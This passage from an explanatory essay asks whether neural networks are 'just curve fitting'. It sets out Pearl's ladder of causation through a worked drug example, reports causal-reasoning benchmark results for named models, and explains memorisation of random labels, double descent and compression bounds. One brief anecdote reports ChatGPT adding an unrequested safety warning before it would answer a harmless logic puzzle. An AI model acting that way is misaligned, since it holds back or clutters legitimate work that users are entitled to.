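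Each network still minimised its own loss, so this is consistent with the descriptive claim, but it shows that the formula for the loss can't fully explain what a network learns. The data may explain much of the rest, which a statistician could readily accept. Simplicia uses similar evidence in Davis's dialogue. Two programs, word2vec and FastText, with different code and training texts, turned English words into lists of numbers that looked unrelated. But when researchers described each word by its similarity to a shared set of other words, the two results looked almost alike. Simplicia concludes that the statistics of English are enough to determine the essential structure. Even if Barak and Simplicia are both right, someone would still have to examine the networks to find out what that structure is.

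Modern statisticians also know that results can depend only weakly on the method, at least for prediction. Efron considers 25 measurements drawn from a bell curve. The median's average squared error is 57% larger than the mean's when estimating the curve's centre, but only 2% larger when predicting the next measurement, because most of the prediction error comes from the new measurement's own randomness.

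Barak admits that the comparison with a student is "hardly perfect either", and it leaves a similar gap, because saying that a network has learned a skill doesn't explain what steps the network performs. Statisticians can't yet fill that gap either. Efron compares prediction algorithms today to estimation before Ronald Fisher worked out its theory in the 1920s, with plenty of good ideas but no principled understanding of them.

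## Judea Pearl's objection that fitted models cannot answer causal questions

Efron's forest could identify which men had prostate cancer, but it was little help in finding the cause. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks that better fitting alone can never enable a model to answer causal questions. Pearl won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for work in the 1980s that let machines reason from symptoms to probable diseases. By 2018 he was one of the sharpest critics of artificial intelligence. *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Quanta Magazine's 2018 interview with Pearl, quotes him in its introduction: "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting."

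Pearl told the interviewer that deep learning had impressed him, because nobody expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. But he denied that it could answer questions such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" He said that associations were not enough for this, and called it "a mathematical fact, not opinion". His claim is narrower than most claims about the limits of curve fitting, and unlike most of them it has a proof.

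### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He and the science writer Dana Mackenzie called these levels the rungs of a "ladder of causation" in *The Book of Why*, published the same year.

The lowest rung, association, is about what we can infer about one thing from observing another. A shop owner can learn from sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Statisticians write P(y | x) for the probability of y among the cases in which they observe x.

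The second rung, intervention, concerns the effects of acting, such as what would happen if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. The shop's records may include days when the price was high, but they may not answer the question, because there may have been a shortage on those days and customers were buying whatever they could find. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets x deliberately, regardless of what usually causes x. A storm is more likely when a barometer falls, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring a storm, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than the usual probability of a storm.

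The third rung consists of counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Two examples are "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" and "Would Kennedy be alive if Oswald had not shot him?" A person who can answer questions on this rung can also answer those on the two below, but the reverse is not true.

### A useless drug that appears to work

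Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form. Mild cases recover 90% of the time and severe cases 30% of the time. The doctors give a drug that has no effect on recovery to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones.

| | Mild cases that recover | Severe cases that recover | All who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 360 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 390 of 500 (78%) |
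| Without the drug | 90 of 100 | 120 of 400 | 210 of 500 (42%) |

A network that learned to predict recovery from treatment would output 78% for patients who got the drug and 42% for the rest. Both predictions are correct when these doctors choose whom to treat, but the difference between them is not the effect of the drug. If every patient got it, 450 mild cases and 150 severe ones would recover, which is 60%. If nobody got it, the same 600 people would recover. In Pearl's notation, P(recovery | drug) is 78% and P(recovery | do(drug)) is 60%.

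Pearl gives a formula that leads from such a table to the right answer when a third variable Z, here severity, affects both the treatment X and the outcome Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z), summed over the values of Z

For the drug this is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. The calculation weights mild and severe cases by their shares of all patients. The misleading 78% comes from weighting them by their shares of the treated patients, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78.

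Giving the network severity as another input would not be enough, because the same table could come from a hospital where the drug works. Suppose the doctors there toss a coin to decide who gets the drug and record the severity a week later. By then 80% of the patients with the drug have a mild case, against 20% of those without it, and mild and severe cases recover at the same rates as before. If everyone got this drug, 78% would recover, and if no one did, 42% would. Pearl's formula would be the wrong one to use here, because it would cancel out the improvement that the drug causes.

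To choose between the two calculations, we have to know whether severity influenced treatment or treatment influenced severity. The table doesn't show this, and adding records of a million more patients wouldn't help. This makes the problem worse than choosing between the line y = 2x and the curve that passes through the same two points, because a single measurement at x = 10 would settle that choice.

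Similarly, experiments on the second rung cannot always answer questions on the third. Suppose a randomised trial finds that 60% of patients recover both with the drug and without it. Perhaps the drug does nothing, or perhaps 20% of patients recover either way, 40% only with the drug and 40% only without it, which would give the same result. If a patient took the drug and recovered, the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 100% in the first case and one in three in the second. The trial can't show which case is true, because nobody can rerun it on her without the drug.

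### What the mathematics proves

These examples are typical. A structural causal model describes a system by giving a function that computes each variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors, together with the probabilities of those factors. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that for almost all such models, data from one rung are not enough to answer the questions on the rungs above. "Almost all" means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

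More data, more computing power or a better loss function does not change this result. Pearl had already argued that a system stays on the first rung as long as it only optimises some property of the observed data. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) makes the point for neural networks, which can match the observational data and still give wrong answers about interventions.

But the theorem applies to people as well as neural networks. Even the best statistician couldn't tell from the table alone whether the drug works. A statistician can, however, add an assumption, for example that the severity of the illness came before the choice of treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues show that even partial assumptions, drawn as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, can make it possible to calculate the result of an intervention from observational data. So the theorem rules out getting causal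 knowledge from observational data alone, but leaves open whether a network could get the assumptions from somewhere else and whether it could then use them.

Pearl thought machines could reason about causes. He told Quanta Magazine that people would first program models of reality into them, perhaps within ten years, and that machines would later propose and test models of their own. He objected to the hope that such models would simply emerge from raw data. *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (Pearl, 2021) recounts his correspondence about this with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Pearl argued that existing knowledge of causal inference should guide any search for causes in data, and he compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is hard for anyone and probably impossible for someone who has never seen a needle.

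### Darwiche on functions and models

Adnan Darwiche, Pearl's colleague at UCLA, drew a related distinction between two approaches to AI in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2018), an essay in Communications of the ACM. The first is to represent knowledge about the world and reason with it. The second is to fit a function from inputs to outputs, such as from the pixels of a picture to the label "dog". Darwiche argues that deep learning succeeded because functions of manageable size turned out to be good enough for many tasks that seemed to need the first approach. He regards this as a discovery more about the tasks than about neural networks.

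Darwiche uses the example of a balloon with a lever resting on top to explain why a fitted function may not be a model. Blowing air into the balloon raises the lever, and a function fitted to enough measurements can predict the lever's height from the amount of air. It cannot predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon, because it contains nothing about the balloon. A function fitted to records of fires and alarms has the same weakness. It will predict an alarm when there is a fire, but a person who knows that the alarm responds to smoke can also predict that a guest's cigarette might set it off, without having seen this happen.

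The distinction works well for the functions in these examples, but "function" is a very general term, as Davis noted and Darwiche accepts. A function from questions about alarms to answers could include a representation of smoke if training produced one. Darwiche questioned whether functions for harder tasks would be small enough to store and easy enough to learn, but he left that open. He wanted researchers to combine functions with models.

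### Causal knowledge in text

A language model cannot sense smoke, but its training data contain many sentences about smoke detectors. Unlike a hospital's records, text includes causal conclusions that people have already drawn. The report of a randomised trial, for example, contains information from the second rung of Pearl's ladder, intervention, and a network can learn it just by fitting the words.

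Pearl accepted this in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with his co-author. When Mackenzie asked whether AI was still on the first rung, Pearl answered that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first warned that shooting people is dangerous, but after more prompting it answered that the prisoner would still be dead, because the second soldier would have fired on the same signal. Pearl graded this answer A+. He still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and expected it to need prompting from scratch for a puzzle about inoculations with the same structure.

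Other researchers were more impressed. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were very likely to produce correct causal arguments and did better than the best existing methods. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that such models refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but did not undermine the value of his causal theory.

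*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) offers a less flattering conjecture, that language models learn which statements of causal fact go together and recite them, as a parrot would. People can work out that altitude affects temperature from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, given suitable assumptions, but they can also read it on Wikipedia. The paper calls the second route a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, because the causal knowledge is then part of the training data. Recitation would also explain the models' mistakes, since there are plenty of false causal statements to recite. The paper's experiments favoured the conjecture, and it judged the models of the time to be weak even at reciting causal facts.

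Most people who know that mountaintops are cold have not analysed the measurements either. Zečević and colleagues suggest reserving the word "understanding" for those who learn from the measurements, but this is hard to reconcile with their own definition, under which a model is causal with respect to a given question if it answers with the right fact about interventions, and "it does not matter" where the fact came from. A better test for parroting is to give a model a causal system that nobody has described.

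Pearl's view had moved close to theirs by January 2026. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Making Sense, he told the host, Sam Harris, that language models summarise world models written by people and do not discover them from data. He said that the models are given doctors' interpretations of hospital data, not the data itself. Harris asked why engineers couldn't put in the data as well. Pearl replied that they would run into the limits of the ladder of causation again, and that such limits are "not crossable by scaling up". He is right about a model that has only hospital records. But a model that also has medical textbooks could take its assumptions from the textbooks and its numbers from the records, which is how statisticians get around the same barrier.

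### Learning how to experiment

A system can also leave the first rung by acting, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the second. Pearl, however, told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning was at "level one and three-fourths", because a program that has tried two actions separately can't infer the effect of taking them together.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a network could learn to experiment just by imitating records of someone else's experiments. They generated many small systems of five variables, A to E. The causal links varied between systems, but D never affected E, even indirectly. In the records, an expert program changed every variable in turn, observed the effects and then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The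 network learned to predict the expert's actions and took none of its own during training.

The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D strongly influenced E. It ran the experiments, used the unfamiliar link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever action had given the highest value. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered at a time, the network also learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, including in combinations missing from its training.

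Lampinen and colleagues ran a similar test on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. Chinchilla had to find out which by changing objects and seeing what happened. Its prompt contained four worked examples, covering two of the three properties. It also succeeded when the third property determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

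The results don't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the network learned about each new system from its own interventions. Passive training had taught it the method for doing so. Lampinen and colleagues quote Pearl's argument about the loss and reply that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". The results of an experiment are still interventional data when somebody else reads about them. The network's success is a problem for the strong form of the parrot view, since Willig and others had written in an earlier paper that causal ability should not be expected to generalise. However, the systems were tiny, with few possible experiments and no feedback loops, and the network had a near-perfect expert to copy.

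Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it performs well when its environment changes. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one. They prove that if regret stays small under a large enough range of interventions on the environment, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions alone. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

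The two hospitals show why this is plausible. Suppose an agent can pay 70 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if a patient recovers, and it hears that every patient will now get the drug. It should refuse the ticket at the first hospital, where the chance of recovery will be 60%, and buy it at the second, where the chance will be 78%. If an agent makes such decisions well, an observer can tell from its choices which causal story it is acting on. Richens and Everitt use the same idea in their proof. They mix interventions in different proportions and look for the mixture at which the best decision changes.

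Their theorem does not show that any existing network is this robust. It covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged, although they expect that it could be extended, and it requires an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable. They also agree with Pearl that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one, so a network that had seen only the hospital's table could not be robust in their sense. But if a network is robust, its origin in curve fitting is no reason to deny that it has causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up, suggests that different abilities may require different amounts of causal knowledge, which would give agents a hierarchy similar to Pearl's ladder.

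### Tests of causal reasoning in 2026

Some tests give the model a written passage containing the causal links it has to apply. *METER* (2026) is one of these, with questions for all three rungs, including one about what happens if doctors clear a blocked artery. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, write that models that do well on reasoning benchmarks have proved brittle on counterfactual questions. They devised a way to check, without an answer key, whether a model handles interventions and counterfactuals consistently. Rejecting answers that failed the check improved results on reasoning tasks for several families of models. Some of the weakness must therefore be unreliability, since discarding bad answers would help little if the models never produced good ones.

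In 2018 Pearl asked for something harder, "a robot scientist that would plan an experiment". *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests models on nearly that. In each main task, the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a bioreactor, has dropped. The system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, and the model gets 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so a model can't succeed by relying on what it has read about greenhouses. To pass, it must both recover at least 90% of the best achievable improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes.

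OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with public weights passed in fewer than 4%. Scores were much higher in a companion test where the question already named the cause and effect to investigate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 50 of that test's basic questions right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96%. GPT-6 Astra got only 62% with the same set-up, so a model that is better at finding a fault is not always better at answering causal questions.

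The share of systems that the three leading models repaired, leaving aside their explanations, depended heavily on what made the system misleading:

| Difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported output but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
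| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes both need a repair | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is closest to Pearl's original objection. A program that relied on the correlation would move the control the wrong way every time, but GPT-6 Astra repaired more than half of these systems. The last two rows show close to total failure. GPT-6 Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts.

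Chen and colleagues also traced where each investigation went wrong. Most of the models with public weights tested a control that mattered, on its own, in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. Models almost always recommended a working repair once they had tried it, so the main difficulty was choosing what to try.

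## Networks that can memorise random labels and still generalise

Pearl's objection would apply even to a model with one parameter, but an older complaint about curve fitting concerns models with too many. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) repeats a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "With four parameters I can fit an elephant", and with a fifth he could make it wiggle its trunk. A close fit is poor evidence for a model that could have fitted any data. By this standard, a network with millions of parameters should be useless for prediction. Belkin (2021) recalls in *Fit without fear* that Breiman was already asking in 1995 why such networks did not fail.

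### Ten points and ten coefficients

Suppose y equals x, and someone measures y at each whole number x from 0 to 9, with a random error of about 0.1 each time. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten coefficients, just enough to pass through all ten points. Its loss on those points is zero, but at x = 10, where the right answer is 10, it typically misses by about 43. A straight line fitted to the same points typically misses by 0.07.

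The polynomial does so badly because its value at x = 10 depends on very large multiples of the measurements. The calculation multiplies the ten heights, from the last to the first, by 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45, 10 and 1, then alternately adds and subtracts the results. The large numbers cancel when the data are perfect, but measurement errors don't cancel in the same way. A single error of 0.1 at x = 5 moves the prediction by 25.2. Even halfway between the first two points, the polynomial is typically off by 0.6. This is overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a sample along with the pattern.

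A curve can also be too stiff. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into squared bias, variance, and noise in the new measurement. Bias is how far the average prediction over many possible samples lies from the truth. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around that average from sample to sample. The table compares three curves at x = 10.

| Curve | Coefficients | Squared bias | Variance | Average AIC |
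|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 30.25 | 0.001 | 8,261 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 0.005 | 12 |
| Degree-9 polynomial | 10 | 0 | 1,848 | 20 |

The bias-variance trade-off is the rule of thumb that more parameters reduce bias and increase variance. If it holds, the error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the number of parameters grows, and the modeller's job is to find the number that minimises this error.

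The last column of the table shows a standard way of doing this, the Akaike information criterion, which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised in the 1970s. The formula is AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. A lower AIC is better. If the size of the measurement error is known, −2 ln L is the sum of the squared misses, in units of that error, plus a constant that the table leaves out. An unnecessary coefficient lowers this sum by 1 on average by fitting noise, and it would raise the sum by 1 on average for new measurements at the same positions. The criterion therefore adds 2 for each coefficient, and the straight line has the lowest AIC.

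In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, an essay for philosophers, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) connect such information criteria to a general principle in classical learning theory that a modeller who allows complicated models must trade some fit for simplicity. Neural networks seem to break this rule, since engineers often train them until they fit every example.

### An experiment with random labels

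Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a network could memorise. They used CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained small versions of two well-known image-recognition networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks, one with a single layer of 512 neurons and the other with three such layers. Each network had between 24 and 35 parameters per training picture.

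The researchers trained each network twice from scratch, first on the true labels and then on a copy of the data in which every picture had a random label. No rule connects a picture to a random label, so a network can get the random labels right only by memorising them.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | The same, with regularisation | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
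|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 89.05% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 83.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 81.22% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 53.35% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 50.39% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All five networks fitted the true training labels perfectly without regularisation. They also fitted random labels almost perfectly, and then did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers used the same training settings for both, and fitting the random labels took only a small multiple of the usual time. The networks also fitted pictures made of random pixels, faster than they fitted random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random pictures are easier to tell apart than photographs of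 the same kind of thing. When only some of the labels were random, a network still fitted all the labels, and its accuracy on new pictures declined gradually as the share of random labels rose.

The regularised networks in the table used weight decay. AlexNet and the version of Inception with batch normalisation also trained on randomly cropped versions of each picture. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network during training. It was not designed as regularisation but often helps in a similar way. Turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered test accuracy by at most about five percentage points. With weight decay on, Inception and the plain networks could still memorise random labels, but AlexNet could not.

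Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network got 77.84% of new pictures right with all its regularisation and 59.80% with none. Guessing would get 0.1%. When all the training labels were random, the network memorised 95.20% of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. The 18-point drop without regularisation is large, but something else must explain why the network still got almost 60% right.

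### Why capacity is not enough

The Akaike criterion (AIC) gives absurd results for these networks. If Inception fits all 50,000 labels with near certainty, ln L is close to 0 and its AIC is about 3.3 million, twice its number of parameters. Guessing at random needs no parameters and gives each label a probability of one tenth, so its AIC is 2 × 50,000 × ln 10, or about 230,000. A lower AIC is better, so guessing ranks above a network that gets 86% of new pictures right. Akaike's derivation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes many more data points than parameters.

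Classical learning theory uses a subtler measure called capacity, which is roughly how flexible a family of functions is at fitting any labels. Leaving out constants, Belkin gives the standard guarantee that the gap between training error and test error is less than √(capacity / n), where n is the number of examples. With a capacity of 500 and 50,000 examples, the limit is 0.1. If the capacity is as large as the number of examples, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can never exceed 100%. The random-label experiment shows that these networks have a capacity that large. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For the cropped CIFAR10 pictures used in the experiment, that is 102,352 weights.

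A tighter estimate of capacity would not solve the problem. Inception misclassified 14% of new pictures after training on true labels and 90% after training on random labels. The network, its capacity and the training program were the same both times, so no theory that considers only those can account for both results. A later forum post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, says that the paper "arguably killed classical deep learning theory", though its author concedes that this is a bit exaggerated.

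The result is also a problem for the explanatory claim, since gradient descent fitted a function to data in both cases. The true labels contained a pattern and the random ones did not, but that difference does not by itself explain why training found a solution that worked on new pictures. Inception could have memorised the true labels just as it memorised the random ones, with the same perfect training score.

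### Choosing among exact fits

A model with more parameters than examples usually has infinitely many exact fits. The smallest case has two weights, u and v, and one example, with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The model's output is u × 1 + v × 1, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, such as u = 1 and v = 1, or u = 5 and v = −3.

Gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to (1, 1). Both inputs are 1, so the slope of the squared error is the same for both weights and each step changes them equally. With a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.4), then to (0.64, 0.64), and continue towards (1, 1). The loss itself does not favour equal weights. The result also depends on the starting point, since the same procedure would reach (5, −3) from (4, −4).

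The weights (1, 1) have the smallest norm of all the exact fits. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 1.41 for (1, 1) and 5.83 for (5, −3). If the inputs contain independent noise, the weights multiply that noise by their norm in the output. When the input changes slightly to (1.1, 0.9), the weights (1, 1) still give 2, but (5, −3) give 2.8.

Belkin explains why this works for any linear model. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it has the smallest norm of all the weights that do. Zhang and colleagues calculated this solution directly, without regularisation, for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified only 1.2% of new digits.

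However, a small norm does not fully explain generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues first processed the digits with a standard filter, the error fell to 0.6% even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The proof also does not apply directly to deep networks, because they are not linear in their weights.

A model can fit wrong labels exactly and still be right on most other inputs. In a geometrical example from Belkin, the right answer is +1 everywhere in a triangle, but one corner is labelled −1. A model that fits all three corners and changes evenly between them is wrong only in the quarter of the triangle nearest the bad corner. In the ten-dimensional version of a triangle, the same mistake affects 1/1,024 of the volume. A picture in the CIFAR10 experiment has 2,352 dimensions, one for each number that describes it, so the effect of a wrong label can be confined to a much smaller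 fraction of the space.

### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured how a model's error changes as it grows past the size needed to fit all its training examples. They trained a two-layer model on 10,000 MNIST digits, fixing the first layer at random and varying its number of units. As they added units, the error on new digits fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict. At 10,000 units, just enough to fit all the examples, the model was useless for classifying new digits. With still more units, the error fell again and ended up below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent.

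An ordinary two-layer network, with both layers trained on 4,000 pictures of digits, gave a similar curve. Its error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, which is 4,000 pictures times 10 classes. The error of random forests, which are not neural networks, also fell, rose and fell again.

The peak comes where a model has only one way to fit the data exactly and must use it, however jagged it is. The degree-9 polynomial had only one exact fit because it had ten coefficients for ten points. A larger model has more exact fits, and some of them are smoother. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 random units and got a jagged curve with a norm of about 695. With 4,000 units, the curve looked smooth and its norm was about 159.

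The example with target 2 shows why the norm can fall as the model gets more inputs. With one input equal to 1, the only exact fit is a weight of 2, so the norm is 2. With two such inputs, the smallest norm is 1.41, and with four it is 1, where each weight is 0.5. If each input is a separate noisy measurement of the same thing, the larger model averages out more of the noise.

This is consistent with the mathematics of bias and variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that variance can become enormous at the threshold and then decrease as the model grows. The mistake was to assume that variance always rises with size. According to *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018), experiments in 1992 seemed to confirm this assumption for neural networks, but later evidence increasingly showed wider networks generalising better. Adding parameters can still make a model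 worse, however.

### Wilson's reply that none of this is mysterious

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks researchers have made too much of these results. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that simple models behave the same way and that decades-old theories can explain this behaviour. Physicists had described double descent by 1989.

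One of Wilson's models is a polynomial of degree 150. Its loss includes a penalty that grows with the power of x, for example 2ʲ times the square of the coefficient of xʲ. The penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁵ is then 32,768 times the penalty on an equally large constant term. The model therefore fits points on a smooth curve using mostly the low powers, and it predicts well although it has far more coefficients than it needs. It can also fit every point of pure noise by using the high powers. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find this combination in Inception. A Gaussian process, a statistical method equivalent to fitting infinitely many simple curves with a preference for smooth results, also reproduced the results of their experiment with partly random labels.

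Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. A modeller can allow complicated functions, which Akaike's criterion in effect forbids, as long as the model uses them only when simpler ones don't fit the data. The polynomial can then have both low bias and low variance, so Wilson considers "trade-off" a misnomer.

Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson's candidate is the length of the shortest description of the trained model. A simplified form of the guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is:

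error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

C is the number of bits needed to describe the trained model in a code chosen before anyone saw the data. Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR10 labels and compresses to 1,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the formula limits its error rate on new pictures to about 8%. The description of a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels needs about 166,000 bits for the labels alone, and the formula then gives a limit of 107%, which guarantees nothing. So C, unlike capacity, distinguishes between the two cases. The 1,000-bit example is invented, but Wilson cites researchers who used a bound of this type to prove, with at least 95% confidence, that a real network with millions of parameters would be wrong on no more than 16.6% of CIFAR10 pictures.

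Wilson makes a good case that neural networks fall within statistics despite their many parameters. This supports the descriptive claim more than the explanatory one, because the formula applies to a network only after someone has trained it and found that it compresses. The formula doesn't explain why training on photographs should produce a compressible network, or identify the method that the short description contains. Wilson agrees that it is still an open question why larger networks seem more biased towards simple solutions.

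Wilson also lists ways in which networks differ from most other models. One is that training finds the features, as in Barak's example of unlabelled pictures, while a polynomial's powers of x are fixed. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to estimate the angle can learn to represent them as similar. Large networks also have unusual loss landscapes. Breiman's small network settled in 32 separate low points. In large networks, researchers can often connect two solutions by a path along which the loss stays near zero, even though the networks along the path make different predictions.

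### Whether gradient descent deserves the credit

Unlike many theorists, Wilson holds that gradient descent isn't essential to generalisation. On this view, most weight settings that fit the training data exactly also generalise, so even picking weights at random until a set fits would often work. Researchers have tried this on small problems, with respectable results.

One reason this might be true is that a large network can compute the same function as a small one with a vast number of different weight settings. If the weights leading out of a neuron are close to zero, the weights leading into it can take almost any value with little effect on the output. A solution that needs only a few neurons therefore leaves many more weights free than one that memorises every example.

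Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) tested the idea mathematically in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, using matrix factorisation as a simplified stand-in for a network. They proved that guessing generalises worse as the model gets wider, and that gradient descent does better than guessing on wide models. Guessing improved as the model got deeper, but the result for width means Wilson's claim can't hold for every kind of large model.

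In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a more favourable result for networks that use the function max(0, z). They assume that a small network, w neurons wide and d layers deep, could explain the data, and that a larger network, W wide and D deep, is picked at random from all those of its size that fit the training examples exactly. The larger network will probably generalise once the number of examples is well above w × d × W × D, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. If the small network is 10 wide and 3 deep and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, this product is 300,000, while the large network has over 9 million weights. The guarantee still holds when some labels are wrong, but it weakens as their number rises.

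This is compatible with the result of Alexander and colleagues, because the guarantee also weakens as the large network gets wider. The theorem shows that real networks could generalise without help from gradient descent, provided a small network can explain the data. It doesn't rule out that gradient descent influences them, because nobody could carry out the random choice in practice.

Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more basic objection to these explanations. Classical theory had a theorem connecting the simplicity of a whole family of models to good generalisation. Newer accounts, they argue, call an individual model simple because it has a small norm or a short description, and then rely on the general belief that simplicity is good instead of a proof. The criticism works well against the norm, which nearly doubled on MNIST while the error halved. It is harder to apply to Wilson's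 bound, which is a theorem about description length. But the bound holds for any code chosen in advance, and most codes would give a useful network a very long description. We have to assume that the chosen code fits the world well enough to give good networks short descriptions, because the theorem can't prove it.

### What a parameter count reveals

A network's parameter count is evidence of what it could memorise, but very weak evidence of what it did memorise. The two Inception networks both had 1,649,402 parameters, and one of them had learned nothing it could use on a new picture. Von Neumann's joke is still a good warning against treating a close fit as proof of a theory, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a model that has also predicted thousands of examples it never saw.

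Networks can also memorise and generalise at the same time, as those trained on partly random labels did. Freeborn notes that people have extracted passages of training text word for word from language models, but that such passages are very rare in the models' output. Language models are also an unusual case because many of them, as Wilson points out, don't have more parameters than training examples.

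None of these results refutes the limit claim. Both the classical guarantees and Wilson's assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, as CIFAR10's test pictures do. Freeborn describes a network that was trained on a set of even numbers to copy its input. It correctly copied other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. Nobody could have told which rule it had learned from its parameter count or its success on even numbers. Finding out requires testing it on very different inputs or looking inside it, as researchers did with a small network that went from memorising its examples to using a general method.

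## A network that learned to add on a clock face

Four hours after 10 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because the hours start again from zero when they reach 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and it works the same way with other whole numbers. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. Researchers have trained small networks to add in this way and then worked out from the parameters how the networks do it. These networks have become the standard example of networks that first memorise their training data and later switch to a general method.

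### Generalisation long after an exact fit

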